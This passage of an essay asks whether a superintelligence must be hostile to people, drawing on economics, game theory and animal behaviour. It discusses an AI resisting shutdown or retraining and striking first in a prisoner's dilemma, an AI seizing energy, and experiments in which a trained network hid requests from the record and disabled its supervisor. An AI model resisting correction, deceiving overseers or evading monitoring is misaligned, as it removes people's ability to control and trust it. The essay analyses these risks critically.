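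Any price between two and ten reports a loaf leaves both better off, with a combined gain of eight reports a loaf. Now suppose the machine has to explain the order and check the bread, which takes time it could have used to write six reports for each loaf. At the agreed price of five reports, the machine gives up 11 reports for a loaf it could bake by giving up 10, so it bakes its own and the trade ends. The person could revive the trade by cutting the price to three, which lowers the machine's total to nine. But if explaining and checking take up more than eight reports' worth of time per loaf, no price will leave both better off.

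Such costs may well grow with the capability gap. The machine can write six reports in 21.6 seconds. If it becomes ten times faster at both baking and writing, it still gives up ten reports to bake a loaf. But people will talk and read no faster, so if dealing with one of them still takes the machine 21.6 seconds, it now gives up 60 reports to do so. The machine could hand such conversations to a cheaper machine, as companies already do with customer service. This might keep the cost low enough for trade to be worthwhile, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

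Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Even if the machine gives ten reports for a loaf, the most it would ever give, someone who bakes eight loaves a day earns 80 reports. If the land and energy that keep this person alive for a day would let the machine write 100 more reports, the machine can outbid the person for them, and it gains by doing so even though it loses its baker. A person who owned nothing would then starve, while one who owned twice the land they needed could live on half of it, rent the rest to the machine, and be richer than before.

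### Horses

Something like this happened to working horses. Their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Railways had taken over long-distance haulage decades earlier, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts over short distances. Motor vehicles could do that work too, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were left. Clark remarks that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it would not have paid for the feed. Hanson makes the same point in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where he writes that most horses "could not afford subsistence wages".

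Horses worked alongside steam engines for most of a century, and their numbers grew. Anyone extrapolating from that record in 1900 would have predicted more horses and missed the decline that followed. This should worry anyone who takes comfort from the fact that earlier machines did not make people redundant.

The comparison fails because horses owned nothing they could live on when the work stopped. They also could not vote for a pension, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. People own nearly everything at present, including the machines. If wages fell below the cost of living, people with enough land or shares could live on the income from them.

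In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson separates the owners of AI systems, and of the hardware, energy and land they need, from everyone else. He puts almost everyone alive today in the second group. If AI suddenly took most jobs, these people would lose most of their wealth, because most of it is their ability to earn. Without enough charity, most humans might then starve.

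Hanson's remedy is insurance that pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. It would be funded by a worldwide portfolio of assets that would be valuable in that event. He prefers this to a basic income paid for by local taxes because the new economy might be concentrated in a few places, leaving other governments with little to tax. It is a neat idea, but people would have to buy the insurance beforehand, and the poorest, who would need it most, would be the least able to afford it. Hanson suggests that benefactors could buy it for others.

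### Wages after human-level AI

Recent economic models differ on how likely such a fall in wages is, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work AI leaves for people. The most optimistic result is about the *labour share*, the fraction of output that goes to workers. Pay can rise even when this share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 50% while output grows from 100 to 150, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 75.

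In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages in all twelve. They also attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. But no machine in those years could do most people's jobs, and an economy with superintelligence would be so different that these findings may not apply to it.

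In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), whether more AI lowers wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily employers switch between workers and AI when one becomes cheaper. More AI lowers workers' share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital such as buildings. If α is a third, that threshold is 3. When σ is between 1 and 3, workers get a smaller share of a larger output and still earn more. A superintelligence that was a drop-in replacement for workers in any job would push σ far above 3.

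Some workers may be in that position already. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI can replace people in tasks such as translation, routine coding and customer service. The wages of people who do these tasks depend on the price of AI, so they fall as AI becomes more productive. The machine in the bakery example limits what the person can charge for bread in the same way. These workers stay employed, but some have to move to tasks that AI does not do. Total output grows, so a government could, if it chose to, compensate them and leave every worker better off than before. The model also assumes that there is still some work in which AI cannot replace people.

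*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimates of the chance that human wages fall below subsistence, which are roughly 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. Nobody has observed an economy of this kind, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Barnett also thinks the economy might be growing by 25% a year or more at the same time, so a society could be richer than any in history while an ordinary person's wages no longer bought enough to eat.

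### Would it bother with us?

Sceptics often dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into a crack. We could not take these services by force, since raiding an ant nest yields only dirt and crumbs.

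Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, so they might accept $5. She thinks a colony could clear the floor of a small cafeteria for that, based on her estimate that about 50 g of crumbs fall there each day. A person charges around $35 an hour for light cleaning. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. The builder with the digger might have left a plate of honey at the far end of the garden if the ants could have understood the offer. A superintelligence could talk to us, so Grace concludes that the comparison between us and ants fails.

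Grace is right about ants, but removing the language barrier helps only if there is still something to gain from trade. She concedes that ants can do many things we can't, and that at some point there will probably be nothing people can do that machines can't. People would then be less useful to a superintelligence than talking ants would be to us.

Grace points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Ants that agreed to leave a kitchen would be better off than if we poisoned them. They would still have good reason to regard us as enemies, because we would have made the deal by threatening them, much as gangsters do with shopkeepers.

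### Making peace pay

If a machine is strong enough to rob people, trade protects them only if the machine gains more from trading than from robbing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law can help make trade the better option. They imagine an AI at least as capable as a person, with goals that differ from its owner's. The owner wants to switch it off or retrain it, the AI wants to prevent that, and each has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs.

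| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AI does, humans get more by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it there might be no court left in which the other could sue. But a court can enforce small bargains, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations already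 do. Under current law, an AI's owner can take whatever it earns, so the AI has little reason to trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is too optimistic, because with steep enough discounting the total never reaches 5,000, however long the trade lasts. With their payoffs, that happens if each exchange counts for over 0.06% less than the one before (3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006). If the parties trade every day, they can discount the future by about 20% a year, and most would discount it less than that. If they trade only once a year, the limit is 0.06% a year, and hardly anyone is that patient. The argument therefore needs a great many small exchanges in quick succession, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of them.

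Cooperation also depends on the trade having no known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Each would then want to attack before the other did, and so on back to the first exchange. A machine that was quickly becoming more capable might well foresee when it would have no further use for people.

In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so each prefers any peace that gives it more than that. If the machine is so much more capable that it is 99% sure of winning, and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it can expect about 98% from fighting. It will then accept no peace that leaves people with more than about 2%. In a vastly richer world, 2% might be plenty. But the figure approaches zero as the machine's victory becomes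 more certain and the war less destructive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the destructiveness of war would give an AI no reason to hold back if it were powerful enough to win with trivial losses.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could still be worthwhile for a very powerful AI, depending on what it lacks. It would have plenty of time because it could copy itself, but each copy would need chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, the AI may prefer to pay people to maintain its computers, since people do not need chips to live. If energy is scarce, its incentive is to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI could end an energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. But it could presumably also end a chip shortage by building chip factories, and it would then run short of energy and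 materials again, which people also need.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research in India, where cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the gap between the two sides was far smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

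In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply mentioned what economists call cost disease. As farms and factories became more productive during the twentieth century, their goods became cheaper, and a larger share of spending went to services that still needed people. AI might have the same effect and leave human workers with a growing share of the economy. This can continue only while there are services that machines can't provide or that buyers insist on getting from a person.

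Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some rights but withhold the rights to copy themselves, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private, because any of these could quickly upset the balance of power. So their plan works only while people can enforce these limits, which becomes harder as the capability gap grows.

### A country to retire in

Hanson thinks people could live safely among machines that had no use for their labour. In 2009 he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares this to emigrating to a country because its inhabitants are sickly. A sensible emigrant would want capable neighbours who buy what the emigrant sells and do not steal. Hanson says that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. People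 will have few skills to offer, so it matters most that the robots respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place".

The Quillette essay points out that working adults could kill today's retired people and take their belongings. It argues that they don't mainly because they fear being punished and fear that one such robbery would lead to others in which they might be the victims. Assadi argues similarly in *The case for AI property rights* that if taking property becomes normal, every owner has to worry about being next. AI systems that owned property would therefore have a reason to protect everyone's property.

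But workers have another reason to protect the retired: they expect to retire themselves, whereas no machine expects to become a human. Robbers can also target a single group. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used it to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, as Assadi's argument would predict, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop the seizures. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson proposes that people and machines live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. This would make it harder to single people out, though an AI system could still tell who was human.

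One of Hanson's readers raised the serious objection that a shared law would also have to prevent any one party from gaining central control. Many machines of similar strength would need laws to live with one another, and those laws might also protect people, but a single dominant superintelligence would have no equals and so no need for such laws.

Even where the law holds, people living off their property would have to let machines manage it. Hanson grants that managers tend to serve themselves when owners cannot follow their work, and that machines might do the same. He adds that economic research so far does not support the idea that owners lose more as the difference in intelligence grows. But that research is about human managers, who are never much more intelligent than their employers, so it could hardly have detected such an effect.

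### Corporations

Hanson describes large organisations as already "superintelligent", because their members can together do things that no individual could, such as design an airliner. Corporations also compete hard and can go bankrupt if they lose, so they are a real test of whether competition makes a more capable agent treat people badly. Most people do not regard their supermarket as an enemy, although *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on the website Edge, calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage. The essay says they have also done a great deal of good, since they mostly obey the law and sell people things they want.

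Law, customers and human staff all help restrain companies, and the history of cigarettes shows what each can do. Cigarette companies paid close attention to what their customers enjoyed, but for decades they hid what they knew about cancer and addiction. Customers can discipline a company only if they have money and can judge what they are buying, and smokers couldn't judge cigarettes. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, described on American television what the company had known. Legal action came late, but in 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion to settle lawsuits.

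A company made up entirely of machines would not have a whistleblower like Wigand unless somebody built one in. It would also have no employees who refuse an order, go on strike or leave for a job they find more decent. The Edge essay predicts that company boards will delegate more and more to computers until machines run the companies. It is optimistic about this, predicting that machines will serve human customers better than humans do, "at least for a while". It presents a superintelligence that runs a government as a much greater worry, because governments make their own laws.

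Corporations are good evidence that an agent can serve people without caring about them. They are weaker evidence against the general rule about superior minds, because a corporation is made up of people and sells to people. It is far more capable than any one of its customers, but much less powerful than all of them acting together through a government.

### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets serve people largely because they depend on human labour and spending. Workers can strike or change employers, and customers can boycott, but this pressure weakens as AI does more of the work and the buying. Eventually, machines could outbid people for land and energy. Governments might not help, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Workers,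 customers and the law could therefore all lose influence over companies at the same time, even if no AI is overtly hostile.

Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Several governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least if they are sound beforehand. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians for almost everything except revenue, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could also replace its officials and soldiers.

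A critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their incomes can still vote for a time, and they might vote to slow the machines down or tax them. But they would have to act early, when they might have little to complain about. If wages rise for twenty years before they fall, as the models with moderate values of σ allow, most voters will get richer during those years.

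### Losing without an enemy

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson distinguishes the fear that richer neighbours will outbid us from the fear of war and theft. His example of being outbid is a house with a sea view. The buyer who can pay more usually has nothing against the one who can't. By the definitions used here, a machine that outbids people for farmland is indifferent to them and not hostile, even if they go hungry as a result.

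People who lose out to a stronger party may see it as hostile even if it bears them no ill will. In the Scottish Highlands in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords evicted many tenants because sheep farmers would pay more rent for the same land. Nobody had to hate the tenants for this to happen. But the tenants knew who had taken their land, and in 1792 people in Ross-shire rounded up the sheep and tried to drive them out of the county, and the authorities sent soldiers.

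Losing a sea view does not make someone an enemy, and neither does losing a job if the income continues. Even a serious loss may not do so if it comes through prices. A translator whose fees fall each year might blame the software company, the clients or the government, or might just retrain. Lower prices would also hide some of the loss, since the machines that reduce the translator's fees make other goods cheaper too.

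A superintelligence that wanted land without trouble could therefore buy it slowly and at a generous price. The sellers would consider it an excellent customer, perhaps for many years, and would change their minds only when they tried to buy some land back.

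## Mothers and infants

A mother's care for her newborn is the example most often cited against the claim that a superior mind must seem hostile. She is far stronger than the child and understands far more, and she could walk away, but very few mothers do. The newborn has nothing to trade and cannot threaten anybody, so neither trade nor fear of the law explains why she gets up at night to feed it. The example's best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on the neural networks behind today's AI.

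### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made his proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He expects any smart AI agent to quickly acquire two convergent instrumental goals, staying alive and getting more control, and he thinks people who try to dominate a machine with these goals will fail. He proposes that developers instead give AI "maternal instincts", so that it looks after people because it cares about them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his reason, that mother and baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, Hinton did not know how to build such instincts but urged researchers to work on it.

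Hinton has repeated the idea many times since. In Toronto in 2026, he said that people should think of AI systems as mothers and themselves as the babies, and that only caring machines could protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called this "the best I can do here, so far". In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he focused on the baby's cry, which can determine what a much more capable adult does next.

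There he also answered the objection that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete its care for us. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports him saying that a mother may long for sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He made the same argument to Zhao (2025) in an interview the previous December.

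The argument is sound for deliberate changes. An agent judges a proposed change by its current goals, so a machine that cares about people will see that deleting that care would hurt them. But goals can also drift by accident while a machine learns, and machines that stop caring may outgrow those that still care, as the growers outgrew the helpers. Hinton claimed in Las Vegas only that "most of them" would keep the instinct. Parents also find ways around an instinct they would never remove. A tired father buys earplugs, and people who would die for their child may avoid having another.

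Babies influence their mothers but do not control them. A baby's cry brings its mother to the cot, but the baby does not decide where the family lives, and it gets vaccinated even if it screams. The same cry could also attract a leopard, so the baby's influence depends on its mother already caring about it.

### Why mothers care

Natural selection can favour a costly kindness if it helps copies of the genes behind it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this into a formula in 1964. In the version that *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives, a helping trait spreads if and only if

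*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Between parent and child *r* is one half, because a child gets half its genes from each parent.

Suppose that nursing a sick daughter raises her chance of reaching adulthood by 40 percentage points, and that women who reach adulthood have two surviving children on average. Nursing her then adds 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, expected surviving children. Suppose also that the effort wears the mother out, so that she can expect 0.3 fewer surviving children of her own in future. Multiplying the 0.8 by the mother's relatedness to the child gives 0.4 for a daughter, 0.2 for a niece and about zero for a stranger. Only the daughter's figure exceeds 0.3, so selection favours nursing her but not a niece or a stranger.

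| Sick child | *r* | *rb* | *c* | Does selection favour nursing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Niece | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Unrelated child | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | No |

Biologists have checked the rule in the wild. Long-tailed tits whose own nests have failed often help relatives feed their chicks, and helpers are less likely to survive to the next year. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* puts a helper's loss at 0.029 "genetic equivalents", a measure of the genes it passes on. The study's figures give a benefit, weighted by relatedness, of about 0.048, which is greater than the loss.

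The rule is not limited to living things either. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, researchers let robots evolve, and the rule correctly predicted when they would become altruistic, even though the robots broke several of its usual assumptions. This supports Hendrycks, who uses the rule to argue against the hope that machines would evolve to care about us.

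Mothers care for their infants partly because of hormones, not because they do this arithmetic. Estradiol and progesterone rise during pregnancy and fall around the birth, as *Experience-Regulated Neuronal Signaling in Maternal Behavior* describes, and rodents lick and retrieve their pups less if researchers interfere with these hormones. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* traces part of the effect to the medial preoptic area, a brain region vital for caregiving. Another hormone, oxytocin, can start maternal behaviour even in virgin rats when researchers put it into the brain, according to *Mother–Young Bonding*, and drugs that block it inhibit maternal care.

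The infant supplies the other half of the mechanism through its cry, smell and face, which set off responses in an adult who is ready for them. Human mothers also face social pressure, because neighbours and relatives would be appalled if they neglected a baby. Hinton lists this pressure alongside instincts and hormones in remarks quoted in Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI*. A superintelligence would face no such pressure unless other superintelligences also cared about people.

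### The limits of maternal care

Even a loving mother and her child do not want quite the same things. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in a 1974 paper, "Parent-Offspring Conflict". In the example above, *rb* is 0.4, so selection favours a mother who nurses her daughter as long as she gives up fewer than 0.4 later children by doing so. For the daughter's genes, her own gain of 0.8 counts in full. Each later child her mother gives up would have had two children, each counting half as much as one of the daughter's own, so the loss counts as 2 × ½, or 1. Selection therefore favours a daughter who demands care until her mother gives up 0.8 later children, twice the mother's limit. Between 0.4 and 0.8 their interests conflict, and Trivers used this to explain why young mammals protest so much at weaning.

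A machine would still have to divide its attention, even though it would have no genes to pass on. If it cared equally about eight billion people, each would get less than they asked for, and some would take that as neglect.

Some mothers kill or abandon their young. *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* lists the five kinds of infanticide identified by the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy: exploitation, competition for resources, parental manipulation, sexual selection and social pathology. Her definition includes fatal neglect. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, poor parents left great numbers of babies at foundling hospitals, where many of them died. In the United States, roughly seven infants in every 100,000 died by homicide each year between 2008 and 2017, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the killer was most often a parent. A species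 with many millions of mothers can survive failures at that rate, but if a single superintelligence looked after everybody, one failure might end the species.

Mothers' devotion to their own young can also be deadly to the young of others. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a survey of 289 mammal species, in 89 of which biologists had seen females kill infants that were not their own. The most likely motive was to save resources for the killer's own offspring. Anyone who builds a machine with maternal instincts should be very careful about whom it regards as its children. If it cared only about its owner or one country, everyone else would have good reason to fear it.

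Males also kill infants, often because this lets them mate sooner with the mother, as with Hendrycks's lions. *Impact of Male Infanticide on the Social Structure of Mountain Gorillas* covers 344 births and 89 infant deaths, 19 of which were strong or possible cases of infanticide. Those 19 were 5.5% of the infants born and 21.3% of those that died. Infanticide accounts for 27% of infant deaths in lions and 60% in geladas, a kind of monkey, according to figures collected in *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior*.

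Comparing a gorilla mother with a strange male is a better test of the general rule than looking only at devoted mothers. An infant gorilla is about equally helpless before either adult, and the same ruthless competition produced both. Yet the mother carries the infant for years, while the strange male may kill it. Neither the capability gap nor the competitive past can explain this difference, since both adults share them. The adults behave differently because of what each gains from the infant's survival and how selection has shaped their feelings about it.

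Human infants don't see their mothers as enemies, which is a counterexample to the claim that a far more intelligent mind must seem hostile. Infants get angry about car seats and bedtimes, but they calm down when held by the person who imposed them. This is only weak evidence that they can judge who means well, since infants also become attached to parents who mistreat them. Adults facing a superintelligence would lack this built-in trust and would know the arguments for distrusting it.

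Children also grow up, and a mother tolerates their total dependence partly because it ends. In old age she may depend on the child she raised. But people would never catch up with a superintelligence. Hinton seemed to accept this in Toronto, where one of his slides described machines that want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential".

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that good carers support the growing independence of the person they care for. In Rousse's summary, the writer Brian Christian adds that good carers often act against what that person wants at the moment. A machine that did everything for us, like a mother who did everything for her child, would not meet Gopnik's standard. Rousse calls this catering, as opposed to caring. It might keep us comfortable, but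 people who never have to decide or commit themselves to anything gradually lose the ability.

### Adoption

People adopt unrelated children, although Hamilton's rule seems to rule out such care. In 2007 the sociologist Laura Hamilton and colleagues compared American families with a child in first grade. Adoptive couples put about as much time and money into their children as couples raising their biological children did. Adopters are an unusual group, because they chose to become parents and agencies have usually vetted them. But their devotion shows that parental care does not require shared genes.

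A mother can care for an infant that isn't hers because the mechanism behind maternal care responds to cues. For most of evolutionary history, the baby in a mother's arms was nearly always her own, so there was little selection pressure for a genetic test. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size because it sits in their nest and begs. The mechanism can also start without a pregnancy. Female rats that have never given birth gradually come to care for pups if they live in close quarters with them, according to the review of caregivers' brains.

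Adoptive parents care for children who don't share their genes, so a machine would not need to share our genes to care about us. But adoptive parents use a capacity that evolved for raising kin, and a machine has no such capacity unless training or design provides it. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about love and parenthood, which might provide some of it, although a model can learn to describe devotion without having any.

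If someone built care into a mind, that care would also have to last. Selection can preserve one party's concern for another, even if they share no genes, when both have a stake in the same future. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* gives the example of a woman and her mother-in-law, who may share no recent ancestor but both have a genetic interest in the same children.

Machines could have a comparable stake in people as long as people repaired them. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat us kindly because they depended on us, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this situation. In the model, lines of AI systems face risks that can wipe out many of them, and people prefer to restore the well-behaved ones, so good behaviour spreads. But a sufficiently autonomous AI population can keep growing while the human population declines, and established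 good behaviour can erode once people lift restrictions on the use of AI.

This makes care built into machines look rather like trade, in that it protects us only while the machines need something from us. Adoptive parents care for a baby they need nothing from, but they don't face rivals who multiply by neglecting their babies.

### The replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a "simplified version" of an idea LeCun had promoted for years as "objective-driven AI", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*. Developers would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete objectives people had given it, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, followed by many simple rules, such as not running people over. The Decoder's *Geoffrey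 Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun also observed that parental feeling extends to the young of other species, including some that people might otherwise eat. That supports the point about adoption, though most people who find lambs adorable still eat them.

Hinton's and LeCun's proposals are less alike than LeCun suggested. A mother gives her feverish child medicine even when the child tries to spit it out, because she cares about the child and does not take orders from it. A submissive machine in her place would stop when the child resisted. Hinton thinks submission will fail once machines are much smarter than we are, so his plan has to work without it. LeCun's plan includes submission as a guardrail, which makes it safer if the machine is mistaken about what is good for us, but the guardrail is useless if the machine can get around it.

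Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency", according to *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026). When she and Hinton shared a stage in Toronto, Li stressed people's shared responsibility for how AI develops and preferred to ask what they could do with it, according to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* Her view is an objection to the infant's role Hinton gives people, since babies have little dignity and almost no say. It does not show that a motherly machine would treat us badly, or explain how people would keep their agency beside a machine that outperformed them at everything, which is the problem Hinton was trying to solve.

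Other critics object to the picture of motherhood. Boran calls it sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton has said that we need AI mothers because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Boran prefers governance and accountability, which would presumably include the power to fire an AI. Harrison Dupré points out in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women feel no immediate bond with their babies, and that attachment often develops over time. The article also quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of an automatic maternal instinct over decades and called it science.

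These critics are right about the word "maternal", but the proposal doesn't need it, because fathers are just as good an example. In a forum post called *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, one father writes that he would give his life for any of his three sons without a second thought. If parents learn much of their care by looking after a child, that even helps Hinton's case a little, because training is the main thing developers know how to do with a machine.

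The philosopher Paul Thagard's objection is harder to dismiss. As Boran reports it, maternal feeling depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. Such a machine might still feed a baby well, and Thagard's argument does not show that only hormones can keep that behaviour stable. But Boran adds that simulated caring is not guaranteed to continue once incentives change, and a superintelligence would face incentives that no one had tested it on.

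### Attempts to build it

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started work on the proposal, and he answered "Not really". Some researchers were already pursuing a similar goal under other names. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) argues that training a model on human feedback cannot make it moral, because the model does not understand what the feedback is about. It proposes giving machines a sense of self and "self-other resonance", so that they would care about others without supervision.

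A year later, Balogh (2026) reported theorems and experiments in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. Balogh reverses the roles, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. A small neural network, the child, learns in a simple simulated world under the supervision of another network, the mother. Simulated people in this world get thirsty and ask for water, and the child has two time steps to bring it. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first. The child also has its own task, which earns it a reward, so every request is an interruption. Balogh compares the child to someone who would rather keep playing a video game.

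The first result is a proof about indifference like the builder's towards the ants. If a learner's reward and information do not depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour when someone swaps the labels "harm" and "no harm". In one test, such a network missed 0.354 requests per step. It poisoned almost nobody, but only because it hardly ever gave anyone water.

Balogh then tried a penalty for doing harm. The child gets 3 points of thanks for bringing water, so it prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 plus the penalty. A penalty of 1,000 fails above a reward of 1,003, and no finite penalty is enough for every reward. Balogh therefore used a veto. The child scores each possible action by its consequences for the person who needs help, rules out the harmful ones, and then chooses among the rest by its own preferences. When Balogh removed the mother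 and raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60, harm stayed at about 0.012 per step in all five runs, the lowest level possible in that world.

The scores must include the later effects of an action. If the water is poisoned and two steps are left, a child that carries on with its own task harms nobody yet, but it then has too little time to replace the water and deliver it. In an earlier test that scored only immediate effects, one run out of five caused a good deal of avoidable harm for this reason.

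In one of two further experiments that bear on the earplugs, Balogh gave the child a way to hide a request from the record. A child that had learned from reports hid requests at almost every step, and its true rate of harm was 0.264 while the reported rate was zero. A child that judged by the person's actual state had a true rate of 0.012, even though nobody had told it not to hide requests.

In the other experiment, Balogh mixed in a voice that always said everything was fine. The safeguard held while that voice had up to 37.5% of the weight in the child's learning. At 40%, the safeguard failed after 27 updates. At every weight that broke it, more than a hundred further updates passed before the child's behaviour became noticeably worse, so an observer watching only the behaviour would have missed the failure when it happened.

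These results are impressive for such a small world, but Balogh's system is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to Hinton's mother. The child's goal is to do its own task, not to get the person water, and the veto stops it from ignoring the request. Hinton's argument that a caring machine would choose to keep caring does not apply to a machine like this, which would get more reward without the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the mechanism if it had the choice. When the child could switch off its mother during training, it got more reward by doing so whenever the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of its own reward.

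The guarantees also require a correct model of the world and a list of harms written in advance. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old scores permitted some harmful actions. The experiments raised the child's reward without measuring whether the child had become more capable than its mother, so they do not test the capability gap that worries Hinton.

Something like maternal influence may already pass between larger models. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model picked up a trait from another by training on its output, even when the output was only strings of numbers. This happened when the two models shared the same base or behaved very similarly. A caring model might raise caring successors in this way, but models have also passed on harmful traits like this.

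Hinton is not optimistic that companies will make the effort. In HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, he says that the race to build the most intelligent AI will probably produce beings that are not kind to us, and that nobody can build intelligence and assume kindness will follow. Mothers show that a being can be far more capable than another and still be devoted to it. But natural selection produced that devotion over millions of years, and when a variant failed, infants died and other families survived. The builders of a superintelligence would have to produce the same devotion without those failures, and so far nobody has shown how.

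## People and other animals

A mother and her infant are close kin, but people also have power over billions of animals that are not their kin, and they treat some far better than others. They pay for operations on their dogs, kill most chickens at about six weeks old, guard mountain gorillas with armed rangers and pour boiling water into ants' nests. People are the more intelligent party in every case, so their superior intelligence cannot explain why they treat these animals so differently.

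The size of the capability gap does not explain how people treat other animals either. Pigs are about as clever as dogs by most accounts, yet people slaughter roughly 1.5 billion pigs a year. In 2021 the animal scientist Candace Croney and the psychologist Sarah Boysen reported that four pigs had learned to move a cursor by pushing a joystick with their snouts.

### A second species

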